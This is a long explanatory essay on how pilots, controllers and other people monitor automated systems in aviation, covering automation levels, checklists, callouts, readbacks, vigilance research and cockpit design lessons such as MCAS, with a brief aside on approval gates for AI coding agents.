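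The 2025 European ATM Master Plan, the long-term plan for modernising air traffic management, has a separate automation scale for air traffic control. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, which is part of the plan, gives the human a different title at each of the scale's four upper levels. The numbers on the two scales do not mean the same thing.

| Level | Division of the work | Who monitors | Who remains accountable |
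|---|---|---|---|
| EASA 1 | The system informs or advises; the user decides and acts | The user, before relying on the output | As under current practice |
| EASA 2 | The system can select and carry out actions; the user can override it at any time | The user | The user |
| EASA 3A | The system decides and acts; the user safeguards it | The user, remotely | Left open |
| EASA 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | No end user | Left open |
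| Master Plan 1, enhanced decision-maker | Automation presents options; the human decides | The human, while deciding | Not specified |
| Master Plan 2, director | Automation proposes the best solution; the human improves it where necessary and has the final say | The human, by evaluating the proposal | Not specified |
| Master Plan 3, supervisor | The controller chooses which aircraft the automation guides and can override it | The controller | Not specified |
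| Master Plan 4, safeguarder | The system runs autonomously under supervision | The human, while the system also watches its own limits | Not specified |

EASA's level 2 resembles the arrangement between a captain and an autopilot. At level 3, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and the 2024 paper acknowledged that future guidance would have to consider how this affects accountability.

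EASA has since started on that guidance. In June it published a draft of the paper's third issue (EASA, 2026), which covers level 3 operations where the end user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two kinds of oversight in the draft, either of which would move much of the monitoring to machines. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors instead of a person.

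Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, of 10 November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and cautioned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

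Under the Master Plan, European air traffic management is expected to operate at level 2 by 2035 and at level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045. At level 4 the system is supposed to detect when it may leave the conditions it was designed for and suggest a return to level 3 or lower. The controller would then have to decide again which aircraft to leave to the automation, so the safeguarder at level 4 has to stay ready to become a supervisor.

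SESAR JU describes humans and automation as sharing responsibility for safety and efficiency. That makes sense only if responsibility means doing part of the work, rather than being accountable for it. Unless new rules change this, the controller and the service provider would remain accountable for separation at every level of automation.

### One pilot, several aircraft

Remote operation makes the problem larger. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA study by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, describes a small number of remote pilots operating a larger number of uncrewed aircraft, for example to carry cargo. In its illustration, one pilot near Fort Worth, Texas, has four aircraft. The first has just taken off, the second is approaching the busy airspace around Dallas, the third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining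 the visual traffic pattern at a small airport without a control tower.

The pilot may have four different radio or satellite links to monitor. Three of the aircraft must communicate with controllers in their own sectors, while the fourth is flying among other aircraft that may be less cooperative. The pilot also cannot look out of the window, so the visual transfer described earlier would need a substitute for human sight. When three flights are uneventful, the pilot has more time for the fourth, but two flights could need help at the same moment.

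Sakakeeny and colleagues let the division of work change with the number of aircraft per pilot, the urgency of a conflict and the state of the link to the aircraft. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer send commands and the aircraft has to fly safely by itself. An allocation that leaves the pilot accountable then makes them answer for an aircraft they cannot control.

US rules already point towards that allocation. Amy Pritchett, whose work with Feigh set out requirements for function allocation, told an aerospace conference in 2026 that section 91.3 also applies to remote pilots, however much automation they use. She said a human can delegate authority to an autonomous system and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). The system can then act in its own way, while the human has to detect subtle problems and take over at once, often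 in situations that pilots rarely practise.

Section 91.3 gives the pilot both responsibility and final authority in the same sentence, so on paper there is no gap between the two. But the section does not require anyone to show that the pilot could notice a problem and act on it in time. That work falls to the people who certify the aircraft and approve the operation.

Pritchett therefore criticizes design as much as law. Like Bradshaw and colleagues, she objects to automation that gives no warning of trouble. She wants autonomous systems to report what they are doing and why, and to signal explicitly for help as they approach a limit. By her figures, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights, and crews usually deal with them as part of routine work. A remote pilot with four aircraft would have to deal with such malfunctions too, unless the automation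 could handle them or report them early enough.

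## Confirming that an action was done and came out right

Confirmation, the lightest degree of monitoring, can establish that an action was carried out as ordered or that its result is acceptable. An action can easily be carried out as ordered and still have an unacceptable result.

In the spacing example, an airliner has to stay 60 seconds behind the aircraft ahead, its leader. Suppose the leader is flying at 190 knots, but the spacing tool is tracking a different aircraft and calculates a speed of 210 knots. The crew enters 210, the display shows 210, and the autothrottle holds 210, so every check of execution succeeds. But the airliner is gaining a nautical mile on its leader every three minutes, and after the first three minutes the interval has fallen to about 41 seconds.

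A check of the result would find this error only if made at the right time. Just after the crew enters the speed, the interval is still 60 seconds and looks fine. A few minutes later the error is obvious, but the crew has less room to correct it. Execution is easier to confirm because the evidence is available immediately.

Checking the result also takes information that the crew may lack. Bhattacharyya points out that a monitor needs the same information as the acting agent, or its equivalent, which often means agents must share much more information. A crew that relies only on the spacing tool for the interval will see a comfortable distance even if the tool is tracking the wrong aircraft. The controller, who can see all the aircraft on radar, is better placed to notice the mistake.

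A speed of 210 knots is a good result for a crew accountable only for flying the speed the tool calculates, but a failure for a controller accountable for the interval.

For a NASA study, the airline pilot Ben Berman observed crews from a spare cockpit seat. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a flight that was climbing through 9,000 feet when the controller gave it a speed of 270 knots, to apply above 10,000 feet. The first officer accepted. The captain programmed 270 knots, and the aircraft accelerated immediately, breaking the 250-knot limit that applies below 10,000 feet. The computer did what the captain had told it to, and comparing the entry with the number in the clearance would have shown no error.

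### Reading back a clearance

When a controller issues a clearance, the pilot repeats its main items over the radio and the controller listens for mistakes. This readback lets the controller catch a misheard item, such as a wrong altitude, before the pilot acts on it.

A correct readback confirms only that the pilot received the instruction. The pilot can still repeat the right altitude and then set the wrong one. A readback also doesn't protect against a controller's own mistake, because the pilot will accurately repeat a bad clearance. At Überlingen, for example, the Tupolev crew understood the instruction to descend. The method also depends on the controller listening carefully. A controller who hears what they expect to hear will miss an error, and the crew will take the lack of a correction as agreement. Everyone else on the frequency has to wait during a readback, since only one person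 can usefully transmit at a time.

Crews therefore add their own check, in which one pilot sets the new altitude and the other verifies it on the display. On one of Berman's flights, the crew was descending through 31,000 feet when the controller cleared it to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude and called it out, but the captain was absorbed in conversation and did not verify it. The setting was correct, but the crew had skipped the check meant to catch a wrong one.

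In the NASA study, errors between crews and controllers were among the most likely to be corrected. Berman recorded 33 coordination failures between the two, a category that includes more than readback errors, and someone corrected 25 of them. Part of the reason may be that other people are listening. On one flight, the first officer heard a ground controller give another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two aircraft nose to nose on the taxiway, and challenged it at once. Even a flawless readback from the other crew would not have removed the conflict.

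### Calling out what the aircraft is doing

In a callout, a pilot says aloud what the aircraft or its automation is doing or is about to do. A standard one is "one thousand to go", which the monitoring pilot makes when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. The call makes at least one pilot look at the altitude and prompts the other to expect the change. It takes only a second or two and rarely holds anyone up, which also makes it easy to skip.

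Berman recorded 211 late or missing callouts on 60 flights, and 137 of them were the "thousand to go" call. Often the pilot made the call only after an automatic chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman counted those as deviations too, because a pilot who waits for the chime no longer provides a warning independent of the aircraft's. The autopilot usually levelled off correctly anyway, but the missing call could have mattered a great deal if someone had set the autopilot up wrongly.

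Crews also call out mode changes. An autopilot's mode determines what it controls and what target it aims for, and a line of text on the main flight display shows which mode is active. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave while working on human factors at Boeing, Mumaw (2000) named two features that make modes hard to follow. Pilots select modes on one panel but read the active mode on another display, and some modes change without any action by the pilot. Remembering a button press therefore does little to confirm which mode is active.

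Mumaw was then starting to analyse an experiment he ran with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens on how pilots check these displays. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers planted false mode displays and wrong configurations, and afterwards tested how well each pilot understood the automation.

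In one of these events, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would hold its altitude instead of starting down at the top of descent. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only 4 of the 20 pilots set the correct mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had stayed level.

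Those nine pilots would have passed an assessment based on where they looked. They may not have taken in the text, or they may have read it without knowing what the mode would do. A clearer display would help with the first problem, and better training with the second. Mumaw had already found that pilots understood automation least well on the vertical path, and that their training covered how to use a mode but neglected why it exists and when to choose it.

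The experiment has an important limit as a test of confirmation on a real flight deck, because an experimenter took the other pilot's role. The results therefore describe what one pilot notices without a colleague who might have spoken up. They also come from planted faults on a single type of aircraft.

A pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else, such as a complicated radio clearance or a daydream. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered during a monitoring task, although the pilots seemed able to avoid daydreaming when they expected a short, important period of watching. This suggests that pilots may pay better attention when briefly confirming an action than when monitoring for a long time, provided they know when to look.

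Pilots can miss a bad result even after it has begun to show. In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), 12 pilots flew approaches using an autopilot. During one approach, an experimenter deliberately triggered the wrong mode, and the aircraft began descending too fast, below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent, an ordinary flight parameter, until the aircraft was significantly off the path.

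A person can recognise a wrong value only by knowing roughly what the right one should be. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the FAA, adopts a British definition of monitoring that includes a "cognitive comparison" with the expected values, modes and procedures. A callout can make that comparison explicit. A pilot who calls "twenty knots fast" tells the flying pilot what is wrong and by how much, whereas one who reads out the speed leaves the flying pilot to work it out. Berman heard no such callout on any of the 11 unstabilized approaches in his sample, where the aircraft's speed, path or configuration was not yet right for landing. The airlines' procedures did not require one, and Dismukes and Berman suggest that they should.

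### Answering a checklist

For most items on an airline checklist, the monitoring pilot reads out the item, the flying pilot checks it and gives a standard response, and the monitoring pilot then cross-checks. For example, when the monitoring pilot reads "landing gear", the flying pilot answers "down, three green", referring to the three green lights that show each leg is locked in place.

In normal operations, the crew usually sets the switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow, and then uses the checklist to confirm the most critical ones. The most common checklist deviation in the NASA study, with 48 instances, was skipping the flow and setting the items while reading the checklist. The crew then looks at each item only once, instead of twice as intended, and misses any item that appears only in the flow. At one airline, for example, the descent flow included a scan of the flight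 instruments for failure warnings, but the checklist did not.

In another 43 instances, a pilot answered before looking at the item or without looking at it, or said it was set correctly when it was not. One captain responded "On" for an air supply that was off. Pilots also omitted items or gave incomplete answers (42 instances), called for the checklist at a bad time (31), recited it from memory (17) or failed to call for it (13).

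A spoken confirmation can easily cover less than it seems to. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an imagined captain who glances over an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors, where everything seems to be in its usual place. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at only the landing altitude selector and replies "Set". The answer is true of that selector but sounds as if it covers the whole system.

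In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization system set to manual, apparently after maintenance. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedures, in the checklist before engine start and in the checklist after take-off. They then misread the warning that cabin pressure was falling, and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people on board died. Repeating the check had not helped, possibly because whatever made the switch look normal the first time also made it look normal the second and third times.

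Better wording can make a checklist more demanding. Dismukes and Berman recommend using fewer items that cover several components and specifying a response for each component. If the response must be a number, the pilot has to find that number and can't just say "set" from habit. Electronic checklists that sense switch positions can also confirm some items without relying on the crew to look. They confirm only that the action was done, so the crew still has to know whether the switch position suits the flight.

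Running a checklist can interfere with other monitoring. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the list just when both pilots needed to be looking outside. Interruptions also disrupt checklists, and crews missed some items because they put them off and then forgot them.

Even so, checklists catch errors. On one flight, the captain had not tuned the navigation radio for the landing system by the end of the approach briefing, although the airline required it. The approach checklist helped the crew find the mistake. And when a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot noticed in 10 of the 13 cases.

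### How often crews catch a deviation

Berman noted every departure from procedure he could see on the 60 flights, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, 194 involved checklists, and 314 involved primary procedures such as flying, navigating and setting up systems. The crews, or occasionally someone else such as a controller, corrected 18 percent of the deviations, though the rate varied enormously by type.

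| Deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 |
| Flow skipped and checklist used in its place | 48 | 1 |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 |
| Equipment or systems wrongly configured | 62 | 32 |
| Failure of coordination between crew and controller | 33 | 25 |
| Checklist not started | 13 | 10 |
| Error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |

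Errors with visible effects were corrected far more often than missed checks. If a pilot dials in a wrong heading, the aircraft turns the wrong way and somebody notices. Failing to verify a correct heading has no visible effect, so a crew can skip checks for a long time before it meets an error that a check would have caught. Dismukes and Berman similarly suggest that the gap may reflect how conspicuous and how dangerous each deviation seemed to the crew.

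The 18 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to a crew's chance of catching a dangerous mistake. Other researchers found that crews trapped 36 percent of errors in audits of airline flights and detected and managed 63 percent in a simulator study, but those studies probably did not count such trivial lapses. In a sample of 31 of Berman's flights, 89 percent of the deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. The crews also had a great many chances to go wrong. One airline's normal checklists had 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman put the deviation rate at probably well under one percent of opportunities.

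The unstabilized approaches are harder to dismiss. In 8 of the 11, the aircraft was still not stable at the last height at which its airline required a stable approach (1,000 or 500 feet, depending on the airline), and the crew landed anyway. All eight became stable before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed long. Monitoring pilots had omitted required callouts during these approaches, when the flight was busiest and a spoken warning would have been most useful.

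Pilots sometimes noticed a deviation and said nothing. Captains who were monitoring responded to 27.9 percent of the flying first officer's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring responded to 12.1 percent of the captain's. The first officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or they may have noticed as many and kept quiet more often. Dismukes and Berman note that a first officer has to consider whether pointing out every harmless slip will make the cockpit tense, and that a captain who corrects everything will seem to micromanage. Some restraint is sensible, though a pilot cannot always tell at the time which slips are harmless.

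Crews also differed widely. Berman saw no more than two checklist deviations on 31 flights, and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. Crews that deviated often before take-off tended to do so afterwards too. Pilots on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for the rest. Flights running late had no more deviations than those on time, which counts against hurry as the explanation.

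These numbers come from a single observer on each flight, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same things. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. Given the eye-tracking results from the 747 simulator, pilots probably verified nothing in some of the checks he recorded as properly done.

Accident statistics do not show how often monitoring works, because a flight on which a pilot catches the error does not enter the accident records. According to Dismukes and Berman, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that inadequate monitoring or challenging played a part in 84 percent of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over a 12-year period. Sarter quotes the board as saying, more broadly, that more than 80 percent of accidents were happening as a result of inadequate monitoring. The narrower statement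 is safer, because most of the lapses were failures to catch an error that someone had already made. Sarter concludes that data on how pilots monitor, and how well, are still limited.

### Gates that wait for a human

An approval gate is stricter than a callout: a flight continues if the crew skips a callout, but the step after a gate cannot begin until a human agrees to it. A gate before an action can stop an error from taking effect, while a gate after it keeps the next step from building on a bad result. As with a take-off clearance, the acting agent has to wait, and the human has to interrupt other work to respond.

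Some confirmation steps are required by procedure but not enforced by the computer. When a crew changes its route in the flight management system, one pilot is supposed to enter the change and wait for the other to confirm it before activating it. On one of the NASA flights, a controller cleared the crew direct to a point further along the route, and the captain entered and activated the change without waiting for the first officer. Requiring input from both pilots would have prevented this, but every route change would then have depended on the first officer being free.

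AI coding agents, programs that write and run software for a user, can have gates of the same kind. The agent proposes a command and waits for the user to approve it. The user can then stop a command that would delete important files, but reviewing commands reveals much less about whether the finished program will work. The user can learn that only by testing it. Like the user of Woods's computer consultant, they may also lack the knowledge to judge what they are approving.

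Confirming outcomes can take more time than the automation saves. In a common arrangement for robots, the human commands a task, does other work while the robot carries it out, and then has to confirm the outcome before giving the next command. In a 2019 study of this kind of teamwork for spacewalks, Ijtsma found that working with robots could take astronauts more time than doing the work themselves, because of the interactions needed to monitor the results.

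Suppose, for example, that an astronaut can do a task in five minutes. With a robot, the astronaut spends two minutes giving the command and four minutes checking the outcome, for a total of six. A faster robot would not help, because none of those six minutes depends on its speed. The robot could still be worth having if it kept the astronaut out of danger or did something the astronaut could not.

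A designer can save time by checking less often. If a job has ten such tasks, a four-minute check after each one takes 40 minutes, while a single check at the end takes four. If the robot gets one task in 100 wrong, about one job in ten will contain an error. If the astronaut needs an hour to redo each of those jobs, that adds about six minutes per job on average, so the single check still takes far less time overall. The calculation changes when a mistake cannot be undone, such as releasing a part that drifts away. A four-minute check before that task is worthwhile, even if checks on the other nine can wait until the end.

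## Following the inputs, calculations and progress of the work

A monitor needs to know what a good outcome looks like in order to confirm one. Catching an error before it affects the outcome requires process monitoring, which means following the work itself. The monitor has to judge whether the inputs make sense and come from a trustworthy source, whether the acting agent is calculating the right result from them, and whether the equipment is then producing that result.

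The word "monitor" in a procedure rarely makes clear which kind of monitoring is required. "Monitor the spacing tool" could mean glancing at the interval once a minute or working almost in parallel with the tool. These two jobs need different displays, different training and very different amounts of time.

### Judging a speed before it takes effect

In the earlier example, a spacing tool that was tracking the wrong aircraft called for 210 knots behind a leader flying at 190. A controller who watches only the interval sees it shrink from 60 seconds to about 54 in the first minute, which could look like ordinary variation.

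The controller could not have rejected 210 knots on sight, because that speed is a mistake when the follower is already 60 seconds behind the leader but can be correct when it has fallen further back. Suppose it had dropped back to 75 seconds. At 190 knots, 75 seconds is a gap of about 3.96 nautical miles and 60 seconds is about 3.17, so the follower has 0.79 miles to make up. Flying 20 knots faster than the leader, it gains a third of a mile each minute, so it should hold 210 for a little under two and a half minutes and then slow to 190.

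To tell the two situations apart before the interval changes, the controller would need to see:

- which aircraft the tool is tracking, and the interval it is set to achieve
- the position and speed the tool is using for that aircraft, and how old those data are
- the wind and descent path the tool assumes for the follower
- the interval the tool has calculated, and when the correction should be complete
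- the speed the crew has entered, and how the aircraft is responding

The identity of the tracked aircraft would expose this error. The other items would help expose subtler errors, such as a position that is several seconds out of date. Radar already shows the controller where both aircraft are, but the tool's inputs and assumptions are in the follower's cockpit, so a designer would have to provide a way to send them to the ground.

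### What it costs to follow the work

Equivalent information from another source is sometimes enough. A controller who measures the interval on radar does not need the tool's figure for it, but radar shows nothing equivalent to the tool's settings.

The monitor also needs nearly as much skill as someone doing the task. A controller who doesn't know how the tool turns a 15-second error into a 20-knot increase cannot judge whether the increase is too large. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where former manual operators were then monitoring the new automatic controls. Those operators relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

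Attention is often the scarcest resource in process monitoring, which has to be done alongside the work. Suppose a controller has eight aircraft using spacing tools, each tool issues a new speed every two minutes, and checking a speed properly takes 15 seconds. Checking every speed would take the full two minutes, while glancing at the eight spacing intervals, at two seconds each, would take 16 seconds.

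The added work of checking automation can cancel its benefit. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge's best-known irony is that a company automates a task because the automatic system does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing it properly.

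She saw two problems. The first is that the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like at each moment, which in a complex process takes special training or displays. The second is harder to solve. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

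That conclusion is right about the calculation but too strong for process monitoring as a whole, because checking the work can be much easier than doing it. A controller cannot recompute an optimal speed in their head, but can see at once that the tool is tracking the wrong aircraft. People may also have information that the computer lacks, such as that the airport is about to change runways. A human monitor is therefore a reasonable defence against bad inputs and implausible results. Subtle errors in the calculation are mostly for engineers to find when they test the system before it enters service.

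When a person must follow the details, Bainbridge recommended that the computer make decisions using methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For example, a spacing tool that changed the speed in steps of ten knots would hold the interval less exactly than one that changed it in steps of one knot, but a controller would be more likely to keep up with it.

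She also argued against relying on outcomes alone, because automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it. For example, if ice forms on an aircraft's wings and adds drag, the autothrottle adds thrust to keep the airspeed on target. The airspeed shows nothing wrong until the engines reach maximum thrust, but a pilot who also watches the thrust can see it gradually rising.

### How an expert pilot monitors

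*A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how skilled pilots monitor. A companion report for the FAA, *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), explains the model at length.

At its centre is the situation model, the pilot's understanding of what the aircraft is doing now and what it will do next. The pilot builds it from current observations, past experience and mental models, which are general knowledge of how things such as the autopilot or the weather work. Monitoring is then a repeating cycle:

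1. The pilot notices a gap or a puzzle in the situation model and turns it into a question.
2. The pilot works out which information would answer the question, and usually what value to expect.
3. The pilot looks or listens, and compares what they find with what they expected.
4. If the two match, the pilot updates the situation model and moves on. If they differ, the pilot tries to work out why.
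5. The pilot decides whether to act, and the action creates new expectations to check.

An aircraft at 20,000 feet has 30 nautical miles to fly before it must cross a waypoint at 12,000 feet. Pilots commonly allow three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so this descent needs about 24 miles, leaving six to spare. The controller then offers a shortcut that removes ten miles. Every instrument still shows what it should, but a pilot who asks "Can we still make 12,000 feet?" will see that the aircraft is about four miles short and can tell the controller before accepting.

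From the situation model, this pilot knows what information is relevant (the distance remaining), what to expect, and the trigger point, 24 miles out, by which the descent must begin. The model would also help the pilot recognise a threat such as a strong tailwind, which would make the descent take more distance. A pilot who waited for a display to show a deviation would learn of the problem much later.

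The crew has other tasks to do during this cycle, so the model includes a way of switching attention. From time to time, the pilot has to ask whether the current task is finished and what deserves attention next. Mumaw and colleagues illustrate a failure to switch with Eastern Airlines Flight 401 in 1972. While three crew members were trying to work out whether the landing gear had failed to extend, one of the pilots accidentally bumped the control column and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold. The aircraft descended for several minutes until it hit the ground.

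On this account, good monitoring depends less on where pilots look than on what they are trying to find out. Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with this. Researchers have found a few recognisable patterns in how pilots scan the basic instruments on a manual approach, but according to Mumaw and colleagues, nobody has identified a meaningful scanning pattern for the whole flight deck. In the 747 experiment described earlier, nine pilots looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing about it, perhaps because they had no expectation to compare it with.

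The model describes highly skilled monitoring, and Mumaw and colleagues expect large differences between pilots. They drew their list of what pilots monitor largely from interviews, so it may be a better record of what pilots believe they do than of what they actually do. The model also does not estimate how likely a pilot is to catch a particular error. So far, it has mainly been used in training. Billman (2025) describes a tutorial that teaches pilots to monitor by anticipating, which means questioning and testing their expectations, and to tell each other what they expect.

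### Controllers who watch instead of control

A pilot flying by hand asks many of these questions in order to fly, but someone who only watches has to remember to ask them. In the 1990s, a proposal known as Free Flight prompted several experiments on how only watching affects air traffic controllers. Under the proposal, crews would have chosen their own routes and kept their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would have become monitors.

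Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman made the most direct comparison in 2001. They had certified controllers (14 or 18, depending on the account) both control and monitor simulated traffic. When controlling, the participants looked for potential conflicts between aircraft and issued clearances to resolve them. When monitoring, they only clicked a button to report each conflict they found. Each controller performed both roles in moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and in heavy traffic, averaging 17. The researchers reused the same traffic patterns with different routes and call signs to avoid giving one role easier conflicts.

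*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a 2026 summary of the experiment, states that controllers reported a conflict 251 seconds ahead on average when they were controlling and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by nearly two minutes in heavy traffic but made no difference in moderate traffic.

The controllers missed about 15 percent of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 percent in heavy traffic, with no significant difference between the two roles. The drawback of monitoring was therefore delay, which matters most when the airspace is crowded and there is less time to recover. The high miss rate in heavy traffic suggests that those scenarios were very difficult. The controllers were unused to traffic without fixed routes, and Metzger and Parasuraman acknowledged that experience might reduce the delay.

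Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, reported more worrying results from an FAA simulation. Controllers practised on an invented sector, then worked four 30-minute scenarios, either controlling or monitoring, in moderate or high traffic. The researchers asked them questions about the traffic and used their response times to measure situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what is about to happen.

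Heavier traffic sharply slowed the controllers' answers when they were monitoring, but not when they were controlling. They also remembered the positions of fewer aircraft after monitoring than after controlling. Yet in questionnaires they reported equally good awareness in both roles. If these results hold outside the laboratory, a monitor's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are keeping up with the work.

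The two experiments produced different results on workload. Willems and Truitt found that monitoring felt easier, while Metzger and Parasuraman found no significant difference. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that a controller who is controlling has less monitoring to do but also has to resolve the conflicts, so these effects may cancel out. In four further experiments, reported in *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*, Hilburn and Pekela (1999) found that workload seemed to depend more on the amount of traffic than on whether it operated under Free Flight. Their controllers also had difficulty monitoring, though Hilburn and Pekela thought better displays might help.

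In most of this work, the controllers were monitoring pilots who made their own decisions, so applying the results to monitoring a machine is partly an assumption. Two other studies are consistent with it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an automated aid that detected conflicts. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict less well than controllers working without it. Sethumadhavan, in a study described by General Aviation News (2009), trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used more of it were worse at detecting collisions, which she attributed partly to over-reliance.

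All of these results come from simulators, and the newest is from 2009. None of the experiments tested the kind of automation that the European plan expects controllers to supervise in the 2030s and 2040s. They still give a designer reason to doubt that a controller who no longer makes the decisions will follow the traffic as closely.

### Why attention fades

Boredom is unlikely to explain the slower detection in these experiments, because detection slowed most when traffic was heaviest. A separate problem is that vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely changes, declines over time even without interruptions.

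Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 research, wrote that even highly motivated people can sustain visual attention for only about half an hour. Mumaw and colleagues cite later work in which performance dropped within 15 minutes. Sustained attention is tiring and stressful, and people cope by taking mental breaks. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that telling pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

Bainbridge concluded that people cannot keep watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose alarm has worked for years is unlikely to be checking it. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. She thought it would be a mistake to introduce extra computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

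The laboratory findings apply better to some monitoring jobs than to others. In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, a talk to an airline pilots' training council, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) objected to equating monitoring with vigilance, because pilots do not typically fix their attention on a single source. The decline fits a safety driver on an empty road, or a crew on a long, quiet cruise, better than a crew on a busy approach.

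On an approach, the greater danger is that something else distracts the monitor. In 2009 the crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was running the landing checklist when a failed radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground, caused the aircraft to behave unexpectedly. While the pilots tried to make sense of two contradictory messages shown at once on the speed brake display, the airspeed fell below its target until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people. Alarms and rest breaks can help with fading attention, but an overloaded crew needs fewer tasks at that moment or a plan for which tasks can wait.

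### Separate and shared sources of information

A monitor can use the same data as the acting agent or a separate source. If they share data, a faulty sensor misleads both. A separate source can reveal the fault, but it may lack the context needed to judge whether a reading is acceptable.

The earlier battery check on a small electric aircraft shows how this happens. Suppose the monitor has only the charge level and requires at least 70 percent for departure. On a mild day with a light load, the next flight needs 50 percent and the battery holds 65, so the monitor stops a flight that could safely go. On a cold day with a headwind, the flight needs 80 percent and the battery holds 75, so the monitor approves a flight that should stay on the ground. The charge reading is accurate in both cases. Raising the threshold to 80 percent would catch the second case, but it would also stop more flights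 like the first.

Checking while the aircraft is still charging adds further errors, since a low reading may mean a fault or unfinished charging. Closer attention would not prevent either kind of error, because the monitor lacks the information needed to decide correctly at the time of the check. Giving everyone access to the same database does not necessarily solve the problem either, as the monitor still has to know which other values matter and how they combine.

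The spacing example has the same trade-off. Radar can show the tool's mistake, but a controller who sees only that a follower is flying 20 knots faster than its leader may object to a good correction. The controller should probably have both a separate measurement of what the aircraft are doing and shared information about what the tool is set to achieve.

### What a machine should report

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and gave wrong readings. Before the first crash, pilots did not know MCAS existed. The aircraft had a second sensor and an alert for when the two disagreed, but the alert did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. The crews could see and feel the nose going down, but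 nothing in the cockpit showed which system was responsible or what input it was using.

A machine that is easy to supervise would report at least what it is controlling, its target, which inputs it is using and what it will do next. Pilots often have to piece this together from indications scattered around the flight deck, and Mumaw and colleagues note that some important information about autopilot modes does not appear there.

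The machine should also run basic checks on its own inputs and report any reading that looks odd. It should report when the assumptions engineers made in designing it and showing that it is safe no longer hold. The call for help that Pritchett asks for near a limit has to come early enough for a person to prepare, and should include whether the machine can finish the task and what help it needs. An account of the machine's internal reasoning is less useful unless it is in terms of the operation, such as "cannot reach 12,000 feet by the waypoint".

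More reporting can make a system harder to follow. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and she preferred displays that show the target beside the actual value. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because gradual decline, though often a strength in people, makes a machine's failure harder to notice.

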